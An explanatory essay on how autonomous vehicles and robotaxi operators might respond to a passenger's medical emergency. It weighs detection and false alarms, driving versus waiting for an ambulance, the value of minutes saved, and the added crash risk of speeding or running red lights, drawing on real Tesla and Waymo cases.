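# Ethical trade-offs in autonomous vehicle decisions: medical emergencies, traffic rules and competing goals

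## The question and the vehicles it concerns

An autonomous vehicle faces an ethical trade-off when it cannot serve two goals at once, so its software, or the people who wrote it, must put one ahead of the other. Most of these choices are routine. For example, a car that waits for a larger gap before turning gives up a little time to be slightly safer. The choice becomes harder when someone in the car has fallen ill, because a delay may be fatal and the quickest way to a hospital may involve speeding or crossing a red light.

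In version 7 of *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility*, Yu, Frank and colleagues (2025) ask whether a vehicle may break minor traffic rules to reach a hospital faster. They also describe conflicts between a passenger's safety and disruption to traffic, as when a car stops in a busy lane because someone inside needs help, and between environmental goals and delivery speed, as when a van saves energy by driving slowly but delivers a parcel later. Yu and colleagues hold that technical decisions alone cannot settle such cases. They say these also require value alignment, meaning that the vehicle's priorities match those of the people it serves and affects, and justification, meaning reasons for the order of priorities that someone could give to those people.

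In a later version of the paper, Yu and colleagues treat emergencies differently, describing vehicles that detect a passenger's abnormal state, contact emergency services and reroute to a suitable facility. They also imagine a vehicle that detects signs of cardiac distress in a pedestrian and alerts the authorities. They warn of false alarms, interference with police work and leaks of sensitive data, and conclude that any autonomous intervention in public emergencies needs clear legal and ethical limits. That is sensible, but it leaves the earlier question open. A car limited by a literal reading of the traffic code waits at the red light. Perhaps it need not wait if the limits include the exceptions that law and ordinary morality allow a human driver in an emergency, but then somebody has to decide which exceptions apply and how software could recognise them.

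### Autonomy and agency

The paper rests on a distinction between autonomy and agency, which people tend to confuse. Yu and colleagues define autonomy as the capacity to operate by internal rules or learned policies without outside control. It covers what the vehicle does and how. Agency concerns its goals, including why it is doing something and what else it could do. An agentic vehicle can interpret or form goals, reason about alternatives under uncertainty, coordinate with people and other machines, adapt its behaviour, and use outside tools.

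The paper treats autonomy and agency as independent dimensions, so a vehicle can have a lot of one and little of the other. A robotaxi that drives faultlessly to the booked address with an unconscious passenger in the back has high autonomy and low agency. An ordinary car with a human driver could have low autonomy and high agency if it carried an assistant that understood the driver's complaint of chest pain, found a hospital and phoned ahead. One of the paper's own illustrations shows a passenger having a heart attack in two self-driving cars, one with low agency and one with high agency. The paper argues that when the passenger does not respond, the vehicle can and should infer what is happening and use outside resources to deal with it.

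They sketch five levels of vehicle agency, which they offer as one possible scheme for what is really a continuum.

| Agency level | What the vehicle can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Non-agentic | Follows fixed rules without understanding context or intent | Basic cruise control |
| 1: Context-aware responder | Adapts to traffic, weather and simple user inputs | Rerouting around congestion |
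| 2: Dialogic | Understands high-level requests and adjusts the plan | Responding to "take me to a quiet place" |
| 3: Adaptive | Clarifies vague goals over several turns, infers unspoken preferences, explains plans | Explaining why a detour is necessary |
| 4: Ethical, social, reflective | Handles ethical dilemmas, forms its own goals within guardrails, justifies decisions | Detecting its own faults and booking repairs |

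The hospital case requires a higher level as the passenger's condition worsens. A passenger who can say "take me to a hospital" needs a vehicle at about Level 2. One who can only groan needs something closer to Level 3, because the vehicle must work out what the person would want. Weighing the duty to stop at a red light against the chance to save a life, and justifying the choice afterwards, requires Level 4. A weakness of the scheme is that its Level 4 example, booking a repair, poses no ethical dilemma, so it gives little idea of what competence with dilemmas would look like or how to test for it.

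Not everyone separates agency from autonomy in this way. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) starts from a standard philosophical definition of agency as the capacity to act intentionally, and draws on Leonard Dung's "agency profile", which counts autonomy among the criteria of agency. On Dung's account, a vehicle that constantly needs human help therefore has less agency. This dispute is partly about words, and the hospital question does not depend on settling it, because driving well and noticing that the purpose of the trip has changed are different abilities, and engineers can build the first without the second.

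### The driving task and its parts

Engineers have their own vocabulary for the driving side. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from a large association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels:

- **Level 0:** a human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking.
- **Level 1:** the system either steers or controls speed, and the driver does the rest.
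- **Level 2:** the system does both, while the driver watches the road and supervises.
- **Level 3:** the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request.
- **Level 4:** the system does all the driving under certain conditions and can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without human help.
- **Level 5:** the system can do this wherever a typical human driver could reasonably drive.

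An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the driving at Levels 3 to 5. These levels are separate from the agency levels above, despite the similar numbers.

Level 4 matters most for the sick passenger because no one on board has a duty to drive, and some vehicles have no usable steering wheel or pedals. Level 4 systems also have limits on where and when they work, which engineers call the operational design domain. A robotaxi confined to the centre of a city may be unable to reach a hospital in the suburbs, even if its operator is willing to send it there.

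SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" because in law autonomy means self-governance, and even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and follow users' commands. This distinction matters when a car crosses a red light in a medical emergency. If the car does so by design, people chose to permit it well before the emergency began.

When a trip cannot or should not continue, a Level 4 vehicle tries to reach a minimal risk condition: a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. The vehicle might pull onto the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and call for help, or it might simply stop in its lane. The usual triggers are a technical failure or reaching the edge of the operating area, though a passenger can also request a stop. Because the term refers only to crash risk, a car parked safely at the roadside has reached its minimal risk condition even if the person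 inside is in cardiac arrest. Whether to stop or keep driving in such an emergency is a medical question that the concept does not cover.

In the strict sense used by SAE International, remote assistance means that a person at a distance gives the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, while the vehicle continues to drive itself. For instance, an assistant who sees through the cameras that an object in the lane is an empty bag can tell the vehicle to proceed. In looser use, the term also covers staff who talk to passengers. In the strict sense, choosing a new destination is dispatching rather than remote assistance, even when the same person does both jobs. An employee who hears a passenger's plea and sends the car to a hospital is therefore acting as a dispatcher.

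That division reflects a broader one between strategic and tactical decisions. Strategic decisions are about whether, when and where to go, and by what route. Tactical decisions are about manoeuvres in traffic, such as changing lanes or choosing a speed. SAE International leaves strategic decisions out of its definition of the driving task because it regards them as the user's to make. It accepts, though, that a ride-hailing fleet may automate route planning and even the choice of destination for purposes the dispatcher sets.

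The hospital question contains two decisions. Heading for a hospital instead of the original address is strategic, and it is usually lawful, since a car that takes permitted roads to a different place breaks no traffic rule. Running a red light or speeding on the way is tactical, and it does break one. A car can do the first without the second. A mistaken detour mostly affects the passenger, who ends up in the wrong place or goes somewhere against their wishes, while breaking traffic rules also puts pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers who have no part in the emergency at risk. Accepting that the car should help does not settle whether it may speed, and most of the ethical difficulty lies in that second question.

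### What is on the road in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had opened its driverless service in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). At that volume, some passengers will fall ill during the ride, and medical emergencies have already happened in Tesla and Waymo vehicles.

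Agency is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 Waymo opened its newer Ojai vans to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, 2026). Riders can interact with Google's Gemini AI in the vans, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). A conversational assistant is one part of Level 2 agency, but the ability to converse does not by itself give the assistant authority over the destination, let alone the speed.

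Features available on the road today include Level 4 driving within set areas, rerouting around traffic, automatic safe stops, remote human help and conversation in the cabin. A vehicle that infers a heart attack, picks a hospital, coordinates with other cars to clear a path for responders and weighs a traffic rule against the passenger's life is still a proposal. In version 7, Yu and colleagues call the agentic vehicle a conceptual category rather than a near-future product, although the later version reports that companies have begun to experiment with agentic features.

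International rules are also new. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulation on vehicle approval is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object by the end of January 2027.

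### Why this is not a trolley problem

Discussions of ethics and self-driving cars often begin with the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. Someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Many people think diverting it is permissible but object to pushing a bystander off a bridge to stop the trolley, even though that would also kill one person to save five. The puzzle is to explain the difference. Later writers replaced the trolley with a car that must hit somebody, and researchers have surveyed the public on whom it should hit. Version 7 of the agentic vehicles paper includes one case of this type, a crash involving a child, a cyclist and a wall.

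The case of the sick passenger differs from the trolley case, in which everyone knows who will die on each track. Here nobody knows for certain that the passenger is having a heart attack, that a few minutes would change the outcome, or that crossing on red would hurt anyone. The violation may well do neither harm nor good. The stakes are also unequal, since the passenger faces a serious danger while several strangers would each face a small added one. The decision can take minutes instead of a fraction of a second, which is enough time to ask the passenger, call an emergency number or bring in a remote assistant. Crossing on red would also break a rule that other road users rely on. A driver with a green light expects cross traffic to stop, and a car that crosses on red defeats that expectation whether or not it hits anyone.

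### A standard case

A hypothetical passenger is riding alone in a Level 4 robotaxi. He has pressure in his chest and pain down one arm, and he suspects a heart attack, but nobody has examined him. The nearest suitable hospital is 10 km away, inside the vehicle's operating area. The drive would take 12 minutes at the speed limit of 50 km/h, plus any stops. There is a red light on the way, at a nearly empty junction. A remote assistant can speak to the passenger, and an ambulance is available, though how soon it could reach him is uncertain.

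The robotaxi can change its destination without breaking any rule. It can also exceed the speed limit, or slow down at the junction, check for traffic and cross on red. Or it can pull over and wait for the ambulance. Whether speeding or crossing on red counts as a minor violation depends on how much danger it creates in the circumstances. Even if the junction looks empty to the sensors, a cyclist without lights may be approaching it.

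## Recognising a medical emergency and choosing a response

A robotaxi has no driver to notice that a passenger is ill, so the passenger must report the emergency, or a sensor or a remote employee watching a camera must detect it. Someone must then choose whether the car continues to the booked address, stops and waits for an ambulance, drives to a hospital, or meets an ambulance on the way. The car can do any of these without breaking a traffic rule.

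### What the car and its operator can detect

A passenger who can speak is usually the best source of information about his condition. The man in the standard case can describe his symptoms, which will give a dispatcher far more information than his pulse rate would. In a Waymo, he can press a support button on the screen, or use the app to reach staff or dial 911. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004 (Tier 2)* (2026), which contains the safety plan it filed with California's regulator, staff typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds. Waymo explains on a help page that a 911 call from the app also sends support staff an urgent notification, and that they may then call into the car.

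The 60-second figure applies to ordinary days. When a power cut stalled Waymo cars across San Francisco in December 2025, emergency personnel in at least one case waited on hold for 53 minutes before reaching a Waymo representative, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. They were calling the line for first responders, not the one for riders, but a similar overload could leave a sick rider waiting too.

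If the passenger says nothing, staff can look through the cabin cameras. They may see someone slumped over, but sleep, drunkenness and a coma can look similar on video, and a coat can hide whether the person is breathing.

Pulse sensors could help with that. Car researchers have long used electrodes on the steering wheel or sensors in the seat belt. A newer method, remote photoplethysmography, uses a camera to detect the tiny changes in skin colour with each heartbeat. *Contactless pulse rate assessment* (2025) tested it on healthy people in a driving simulator and suggests that a car could one day stop automatically in an emergency. The method is harder to use on real roads, according to *Optimize-at-Capture* (2026), and although adding infrared cameras or radar makes it more reliable, most current vehicles lack that combination. Much of this work also concerns drivers, and steering-wheel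 electrodes can't monitor a passenger in the back.

The 2026 Tesla Model Y has a cabin radar that can reportedly detect heartbeats and breathing, but according to EVXL's *Tesla FSD v14 Drove a Man to the ER*, the car had no software to act on the data.

Wearables are further along. Google's Pixel Watch 3 can detect a loss of pulse, which matters because most cases happen with no witness, when the victim cannot call for help, according to *Smartwatch-based detection of loss of pulse*. In *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch*, van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues report a case in which an algorithm identified a spontaneous cardiac arrest from a watch's signals. They say larger real-time trials should come next.

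A watch that detects a lost pulse would still miss the passenger in the standard case, who is having a heart attack. In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. In a heart attack, a blocked artery starves part of the heart muscle, but the heart usually keeps beating and the pulse may look normal. Doctors diagnose a heart attack with an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and blood tests, and they need a brain scan to tell one kind of stroke from another. Of these conditions, sensors detect cardiac arrest best, but a drive to hospital helps it least.

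### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an operator did fit a good detector. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that set it off, and specificity is the share of healthy people for whom it stays silent. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common emergencies are. If *p* is the proportion of rides with an emergency, then

share of alarms that are real = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

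*Just in time* (Somani and Rogers, 2024) gives a favourable example of accuracy, a smartwatch algorithm with 98% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity for cardiac arrest in a validation study. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Smartwatches for the Detection of Cardiac Arrhythmia* gives a less favourable one, having pooled studies of irregular heartbeats and found 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. For scale, Waymo reported more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week in January 2026. Nobody publishes the rate of emergencies, so the rates below are assumptions.

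| Accuracy of detector (sensitivity, specificity) | Assumed emergencies | Real alarms a week | False alarms a week | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, 99.9% | 1 in 10,000 rides | 44 | 450 | 9% |
| 98%, 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 rides | 4 | 450 | 1% |
| 100%, 95% | 1 in 10,000 rides | 45 | 22,498 | 0.2% |

Even the better detector gives about ten false alarms for each real one. The true ratio could easily be worse, because the calculation assumes only one chance of error per ride, while a sensor that takes a reading every few seconds has hundreds of chances.

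Staff could rule out many false alarms by calling into the car, which takes a short phone call per alarm. Suppose they do this after each alarm in the table's first row, and nine in ten of the healthy passengers answer that they are fine. That leaves 45 false alarms and 44 real ones, so about half of the remaining alarms are real. Calling works less well for people who are ill but say they are fine. This is common enough with heart attacks that staff should ask about symptoms as well as whether the passenger is all right.

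It also fails with people who are asleep. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that Austin recorded 99 calls about unresponsive riders in Waymo's first nine months there, citing Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service. Remote staff try to check on the rider through the car's speakers and cameras, and if the rider doesn't respond, company protocols often require them to call 911. If the staff cannot tell whether the rider is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of calls about unresponsive riders end with a trip to hospital, which would be about three of the 99.

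In Los Angeles, one man woke to find firefighters opening the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025.

The 3% figure is close to a real-world test of the calculation, although it leaves out anyone crews treated on the spot. It is low even though staff have already tried to talk to the rider, because that check screens out people who can answer but not those who are asleep. A taxi driver would shake the person's shoulder. A robotaxi can't do that, but it could at least turn up the lights and sound a loud alarm before anyone sends an ambulance. Patterson worries that these calls tie up crews other people may need.

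How sure the operator needs to be that an alarm is real depends on the response it triggers. A voice call is justified even if only one alarm in a thousand is real. Sending an ambulance requires stronger evidence, because a crew attending a passenger who is only asleep cannot attend anyone else. Crossing a red light requires stronger evidence still, because if the alarm is false, it puts other people at risk for no benefit.

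### Passengers who lie

Sensors and passengers will sometimes raise false alarms by mistake, but passengers may also lie, and how often they do depends on what they gain from it. If saying "I have chest pain" makes the car drive faster, someone who is late for a flight has a reason to say it, and more people will do so once they learn that it works.

The simplest defence against false claims of illness is to make them useless to a liar. The car could respond to a claim only by driving to an emergency department or an ambulance, never by driving faster to the original address. It could also call 911 automatically, so that the passenger has to repeat the claim to a trained dispatcher while staff watch on camera. Few people who are late for a flight want to be taken to a hospital. The defence is weaker against someone who wants to go there anyway, such as a visitor or an employee who is late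 for a shift.

Operators can also penalise false claims afterwards. Waymo keeps a record of every contact with support staff and may close the accounts of people who break its terms, and many places punish false reports to emergency services. But penalties should apply only to proven deceit, not to mistakes. People having heart attacks often delay calling because they fear making a fuss over indigestion, and a warning about fines would give them another reason to wait. Nor should staff demand proof before they call 911, because disbelieving someone who is telling the truth could kill them, while a lie wastes some of an ambulance crew's time.

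### Three real cases

On 15 November 2025 a man travelling from Atlanta to Birmingham, Alabama, developed severe chest pain in a Tesla Model Y. The car was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, so he was legally its driver and had to watch the road. He phoned his son. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Navigates to Safety in a Medical Emergency* (2026) reports that the son, an authorised user of the car, remotely changed its destination to the nearest hospital and alerted the staff there.

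EVXL, relying largely on the family's account, adds that the grandfather joined the call and reached an uncle, who knew of a hospital in Carrollton, Georgia. The car had already passed the exit, so it turned round at the next one. The barely conscious father switched the car to "Mad Max", its fast driving profile, which can reach 85 mph on highways. US regulators had begun investigating that profile the month before, after reports of speeding.

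The relatives chose the hospital, the son entered it as the destination, the father chose the driving style and the software handled the manoeuvres. Neither account reports a specific traffic violation. The car may well have been speeding, given the driving style. The driver could barely stay conscious, so he was not supervising it as a Level 2 system requires.

Doctors found a severe heart attack, with three arteries needing urgent treatment. The family says they were told he would have died if he had pulled over and waited. That may be right, but he called at about 3:50 am, and at 4:31 the car was still 9.4 miles from the hospital. An ambulance might have reached him in that time. Neither account mentions a call to 911, so we don't know how long an ambulance would have taken.

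Tesla is publicising this drive, but in a disclaimer it tells anyone with heart attack symptoms to pull over safely, stop and call 911. That advice is sound as a general rule. People tend to hear about the drivers who survive such trips, because companies do not promote trips in which the driver dies.

Three weeks later, on 8 December, a woman in labour gave birth in a Waymo on her way to a San Francisco hospital. The company's support team noticed "unusual activity", called her and alerted 911, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo would not explain how the car or its staff knew something was wrong. *Passenger gives birth in Waymo on way to San Francisco hospital* (6abc, 2025) reports that the car kept going while staff made the calls, and that it reached the hospital before emergency services reached the car. The passenger had chosen the destination before the ride began, and staff in effect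 chose to let the trip continue. Neither report mentions the car breaking any rules.

In the third case, the car stopped. In a February 2026 post quoted in NDTV's *Tesla's Self-Driving Feature Saves Man's Life, Musk Reacts*, Rishi Vohra wrote that he had passed out on a freeway after a long fast and a severe allergic reaction to medicine. The driver-monitoring system detected that he was unresponsive, and the car slowed, switched on its hazard lights and pulled onto the shoulder. His wife, who had been on the phone with him, used a location-sharing app to direct emergency services, who found him within five minutes. After they treated him, he had the Tesla drive him the rest of the way to hospital. This account also includes no broken traffic rule, but it comes from one grateful owner.

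In these cases, the only choice software made was to stop, and it did not need a diagnosis to do so. A Level 2 car has to stop when its driver no longer responds, whether the driver is ill or asleep. A robotaxi has no such trigger, because its passengers are free to sleep.

### Driving against waiting

In its safety plan, Waymo gives the example of staff calling 911 to send help to the vehicle's location when a rider has a medical problem. The plan does not describe sending the car to a hospital, although riders can change the destination themselves. Whether staff should change it for them depends on the illness and on how far away the ambulance is.

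How soon treatment starts and how soon the patient reaches a hospital both matter. Suppose that, in the standard case, an ambulance could arrive in 8 minutes, the crew would treat the man at the roadside for 10 minutes, and the drive to hospital would take 12 minutes in either vehicle. Suppose also that the ambulance is coming from the direction of the hospital at about the car's speed, so the two could meet after 4 minutes if the car drove towards it.

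| Response | Treatment starts | Patient reaches hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | 8 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Drive to hospital | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Meet the ambulance | 4 minutes | 22 minutes |

With these numbers, driving gets him to hospital 18 minutes sooner than waiting for the ambulance, but delays the start of treatment by 4 minutes. If the ambulance were 20 minutes away, driving would get him both to hospital and to treatment sooner.

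**Cardiac arrest.** Survival depends almost entirely on how soon treatment starts. The patient needs immediate chest compressions and a shock from a defibrillator, and an ambulance crew can provide both. Somani and Rogers cite a fall in survival of nearly 18% for every minute that defibrillation is delayed. If each minute removes 18% of the remaining chance, a patient keeps about 45% of the original chance after 4 minutes, 20% after 8 and 9% after 12. Waiting for the ambulance would then give the man about twice the chance of survival that driving would.

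Stopping also lets bystanders help a passenger who is travelling alone. If the car unlocks its doors, they can give chest compressions or fetch a public defibrillator while a dispatcher coaches them over the car's speakers. The car should therefore stop where there are people rather than on an empty shoulder.

**Heart attack.** An ambulance crew can give aspirin, record an electrocardiogram, choose a hospital that can open a blocked artery at any hour, and send the results ahead so that a team is ready. Most importantly, they carry a defibrillator in case the heart attack turns into a cardiac arrest, which can happen without warning. A robotaxi offers none of this, so for the man in the standard case, an ambulance 8 minutes away is probably the better choice, and meeting it on the way is better still if dispatchers can arrange it. The drive looks much better if help is half an hour away.

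An ambulance crew can do less for a stroke, because doctors must scan the patient's brain before giving a drug to dissolve a clot. In most places the scanner is at the hospital, so reaching a suitable hospital quickly matters more, which makes going by car a stronger option. The crew still helps by protecting the patient's breathing, noting when the symptoms began and warning the hospital. A robotaxi operator could also warn the hospital and report when the symptoms began, but could not help a passenger who started to choke.

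**Severe bleeding.** The strongest evidence for private transport concerns gunshot and stab wounds. *Association of Prehospital Mode of Transport With Mortality in Penetrating Trauma* (Wandling et al., 2018) compared 103,029 patients in large US cities. Among those who came by private vehicle, 2.2% died, compared with 11.6% of those who came by ground ambulance. After adjusting for differences including the severity of injury, the researchers still found 62% lower odds of death for private vehicles, although ambulances carrying the worst cases could explain most of the unadjusted gap. A plausible reason for the lower odds is that these patients need surgery and roadside care delays it.

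Even so, the study was observational, and adjustment cannot remove every difference between people whose friends can get them into a car and those whose friends cannot. Those friends could also press on the wound during the drive, whereas a robotaxi passenger may be alone. The finding does not apply to heart attacks, for which ambulance crews provide important treatment before the patient reaches the hospital.

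These are reasons to call 911 first and let a dispatcher choose the response, since the dispatcher can ask about symptoms and knows where the ambulances are. The call matters most if the car is to meet an ambulance on the way, because the dispatcher needs the car's live location and both vehicles need a safe place to stop. If the car leaves for a hospital without telling anyone, an ambulance may go to the car's old location.

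Local knowledge also matters, because the nearest hospital is not always suitable. The Carrollton hospital happened to have heart specialists on call around the clock, but the Tesla driver's family did not know that. Half of Waymo's remote operators work in Arizona or Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), so few of them can know the hospitals in every city the company serves. Waymo has a US-based team for dealing with first responders, but a current list of what each hospital treats, built into the dispatch software, would be more reliable than anyone's memory.

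### When the passenger cannot answer

A conscious adult who understands the risk can normally refuse to go to hospital, and a robotaxi should not take him there against his will. In many countries, law and medical ethics let rescuers treat an unconscious person, who can neither agree nor refuse, on the assumption that he would want it. The same reasoning supports calling an ambulance for an unresponsive rider, and probably driving him to hospital if no ambulance is near. It is weaker when the rider is most likely asleep, because he may wake up in an emergency department and face a large bill for care he did not need.

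Operators could settle much of this in advance by asking riders, when they open an account, whom to call, which hospital they prefer and whether staff may change the destination if the rider stops responding. The response in the Tesla case worked partly because the father had already made his son an authorised user. Vohra's wife could direct the emergency services because the couple already used a location-sharing app.

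Monitoring is harder to justify by presumed consent, because it happens on every ride and nearly all riders are well. Cameras that help in an emergency also have other uses. Waymo says it uses its cabin cameras to check for cleanliness, lost items and rule-breaking, among other things. Pulse data would be even more sensitive. Heart readings could serve as forensic evidence after a crash, which *Optimize-at-Capture* presents as a benefit, but some riders would see that as a reason to refuse the sensor.

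A reasonable compromise would be to process the readings inside the car, delete them at the end of the ride unless there was an alarm, and share them only with the people responding to it. Riders could switch off pulse sensing and accept that a silent emergency might then go unnoticed. They can make that choice only if they know what the car senses, so Waymo's refusal to explain how it noticed the birth is a problem even though the ride ended well.

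## How much time a violation saves and what risk it adds

Suppose no ambulance is close enough to be worth waiting for, so the robotaxi is driving the man in the standard case to hospital. Whether it should also speed or run a red light depends partly on how much the minutes saved would help him and how much danger the violation would add for him and for everyone the car passes.

### The minutes gained

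At a steady 60 km/h, the drive takes 10 minutes instead of 12, so speeding saves two minutes at most. It saves less if the car gets stuck behind slower traffic, and nothing if the car only reaches the next red light sooner. Crossing on red saves the rest of the red phase, perhaps a minute.

Ambulance data provide a check on these figures. *Effect of urgency level on prehospital emergency transport times* (Valentin, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) compared 10,939 ambulance trips in central Denmark with Google Maps' estimates for the same routes in similar conditions. At the highest urgency level, Danish ambulances may speed, run red lights and drive on the pavement. They were faster than the estimates by 2.4 minutes on trips under 10 km and by 4.7 minutes on trips of 10 to 20 km. *Is Use of Warning Lights and Sirens Associated With Increased Risk* (Watanabe, Patterson and colleagues, 2019) put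 the usual saving from lights and sirens in the United States at one to three minutes. Those ambulances broke several rules at once while other drivers moved aside, so two minutes is a generous estimate of what a robotaxi without a siren would save by speeding alone.

The Danish data also show that most patients do not need the extra speed. Dispatchers sent out 8,209 trips at the highest urgency, but only 1,981 kept that level on the way to hospital. In the other three-quarters, the crew saw the patient and decided to drive normally, a judgement that a robotaxi has no crew to make.

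### What a minute is worth to the patient

**Heart attack.** The most important factor is how soon doctors reopen the blocked artery, usually by threading a small balloon into it (angioplasty). *Time delay to treatment and mortality in primary angioplasty* (2004) followed 1,791 angioplasty patients. Within a year 5.8% had died, and each 30 minutes of delay multiplied the risk of death by 1.075. If the effect builds up evenly, a two-minute delay multiplies the risk by 1.075^(2/30), or about 1.005. For patients with a 5.8% risk, that means 28 more deaths per 100,000, or about one in 3,600. The study's 95% confidence interval corresponds to 3 to 54 more deaths per 100,000.

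Delay probably does more harm if the heart attack has left the patient in shock, meaning the heart no longer pumps enough blood to the organs. If ten minutes' delay killed 3 more of every 100 such patients, saving two minutes would prevent 600 deaths per 100,000 patients. That figure is uncertain because earlier studies had conflicting results on how delay affects mortality in shock, as Saito, Inohara and colleagues (2024) note in *Door-to-Balloon Time and Mortality in STEMI With Cardiogenic Shock*.

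**Stroke.** The brain loses an estimated 1.9 million neurons a minute in a typical large stroke, according to *Door-to-Needle Optimization in Acute Ischemic Stroke*. Researchers usually measure the harm from delay in healthy life lost, since many patients survive with a disability. *Stroke Thrombolysis* used data on 2,258 Australian and Finnish patients who received a clot-dissolving drug, and estimated that each minute saved gave them an average of 1.8 more days of healthy life. Very old patients with severe strokes gained 0.6 of a day per minute saved.

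Each minute saved matters more for patients who have thrombectomy, in which doctors pull the clot out through a catheter. NeurologyLive's *Endovascular therapy every minute counts* reports a gain of three months free of disability for every 20 minutes saved, or about 4.5 days a minute. *Healthy Life-Year Costs of Treatment Speed From Arrival to Endovascular Thrombectomy* (2021) gives a higher figure, 2.2 hours for every second, or about 5.5 days a minute, but found that the loss came mainly from delays after the patient reached hospital, which a faster drive would not shorten.

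To compare days of healthy life with road deaths, suppose that a pedestrian killed by the car would have lived another 40 years, or about 14,600 days. Giving the clot-dissolving drug two minutes sooner is worth 3.6 days, which equals about a one in 4,000 chance of saving someone with 40 years left to live, or 25 per 100,000. Starting thrombectomy two minutes sooner is worth 9 days, at 4.5 days a minute, which equals a chance of about 60 per 100,000.

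Results from ordinary practice are in the same range. In *Treatment time metrics and functional outcomes after endovascular thrombectomy*, Qiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied 288 patients at one Chinese hospital, about 15% of whom died, and found that each hour of delay raised the odds of death by 10%. At that rate, a two-minute delay would add about 40 deaths per 100,000 patients.

**Cardiac arrest.** Each minute matters far more here. In *Influence of advanced life support response time on out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, which covered 4,278 cases in Taipei, each minute's delay in the arrival of an advanced ambulance crew cut the chance of survival by 7%. Somani and Rogers cite a steeper decline for defibrillation, 18% a minute. The Taipei figure is perhaps lower because bystanders or a basic crew had often already begun treatment. Defibrillation also works less well the later it is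 given. In *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, the first shock stopped the abnormal rhythm in 93% of patients who received it within six minutes, but in 75% after the longest delays.

*Timing is survival* expresses the decline as a formula:

chance of survival after *t* minutes = *S*₀ × (1 − *r*)^(*t* − *t*₀)

Here *S*₀ is the chance of survival at the usual response time *t*₀, and *r* is the share lost each minute. With *r* at 18%, a patient whose heart stops at the start of the drive keeps 14% of his original chance if the car speeds and arrives in 10 minutes, compared with 9% at the speed limit. Stopping to meet an ambulance 8 minutes away is better than either. Even though ambulance crews can treat a patient on the move, patients are less likely to survive if the crew drives them to hospital during resuscitation,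 according to *Termination of Resuscitation Rules and Survival Among Patients With Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, and international guidelines advise against doing so routinely.

### How speed changes the risk of a fatal crash

The best-known estimate comes from the power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson developed in the 1980s:

crashes at new speed = crashes at old speed × (new speed / old speed)^*n*

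*Discovering Speed Changes of Vehicles from Audio Data* explains that the model has six equations with different exponents because speed affects severe crashes more than mild ones. The usual exponent for fatal crashes is 4. *Drivers' behavior confronting fixed and point-to-point speed enforcement camera* uses 3 for deaths and serious injuries together. With these exponents, going from 50 to 60 km/h multiplies fatal crashes by 1.2^4, or about 2.1, and deaths and serious injuries by 1.2^3, or about 1.7.

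Braking explains much of the added risk from speeding. If two cars start braking at the same point, one from 50 km/h and one from 60, the faster car is still doing about 33 km/h where the slower one stops. It would hit a pedestrian standing just beyond that point, whom the slower car would not reach. In practice the gap is larger, because the faster car also travels further before its brakes engage.

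The power model has a flaw that the researcher Ezra Hauer pointed out. It gives a 20% rise in speed the same effect whether the car starts at 20 km/h or 100, which is implausible, as *Investigating speed-safety association* recounts. Rune Elvik, a Norwegian researcher, therefore worked out an exponential version, which *Effect of 20 mph speed limits on traffic injuries in Edinburgh, UK* applied to city streets:

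casualties after = casualties before × e^(*b* × change in average speed)

The value of *b* depends on the severity of the injury and on the range of speeds.

Both versions describe what happens when the average speed of all the traffic on a road changes. This limitation matters more for the robotaxi, which would be going faster than the cars around it. Kloeden and colleagues, whose work the same review describes, studied individual vehicles and also found that risk rises exponentially with speed. The robotaxi's risk could therefore more than double.

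Even so, the starting risk is tiny. At a rate slightly worse than the US average, roughly one person dies for every 100 million km of driving. That is one death per 10 million trips of 10 km, counting people killed inside and outside the car. Doubling the risk adds one death per 10 million trips, or 0.01 deaths per 100,000 trips, and quadrupling it adds 0.03 per 100,000.

### What happens when ambulances break the rules

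Ambulances offer more direct evidence, since their drivers break traffic rules every day to help patients. Watanabe and colleagues examined 19 million emergency responses in the United States in 2016. On the way to hospital, ambulances had 17.1 crashes per 100,000 trips with lights and sirens and 7.0 without, a difference of about one crash per 10,000 trips. After adjusting for factors such as the type of agency and the time of day, the researchers found that lights and sirens nearly tripled the odds of a crash.

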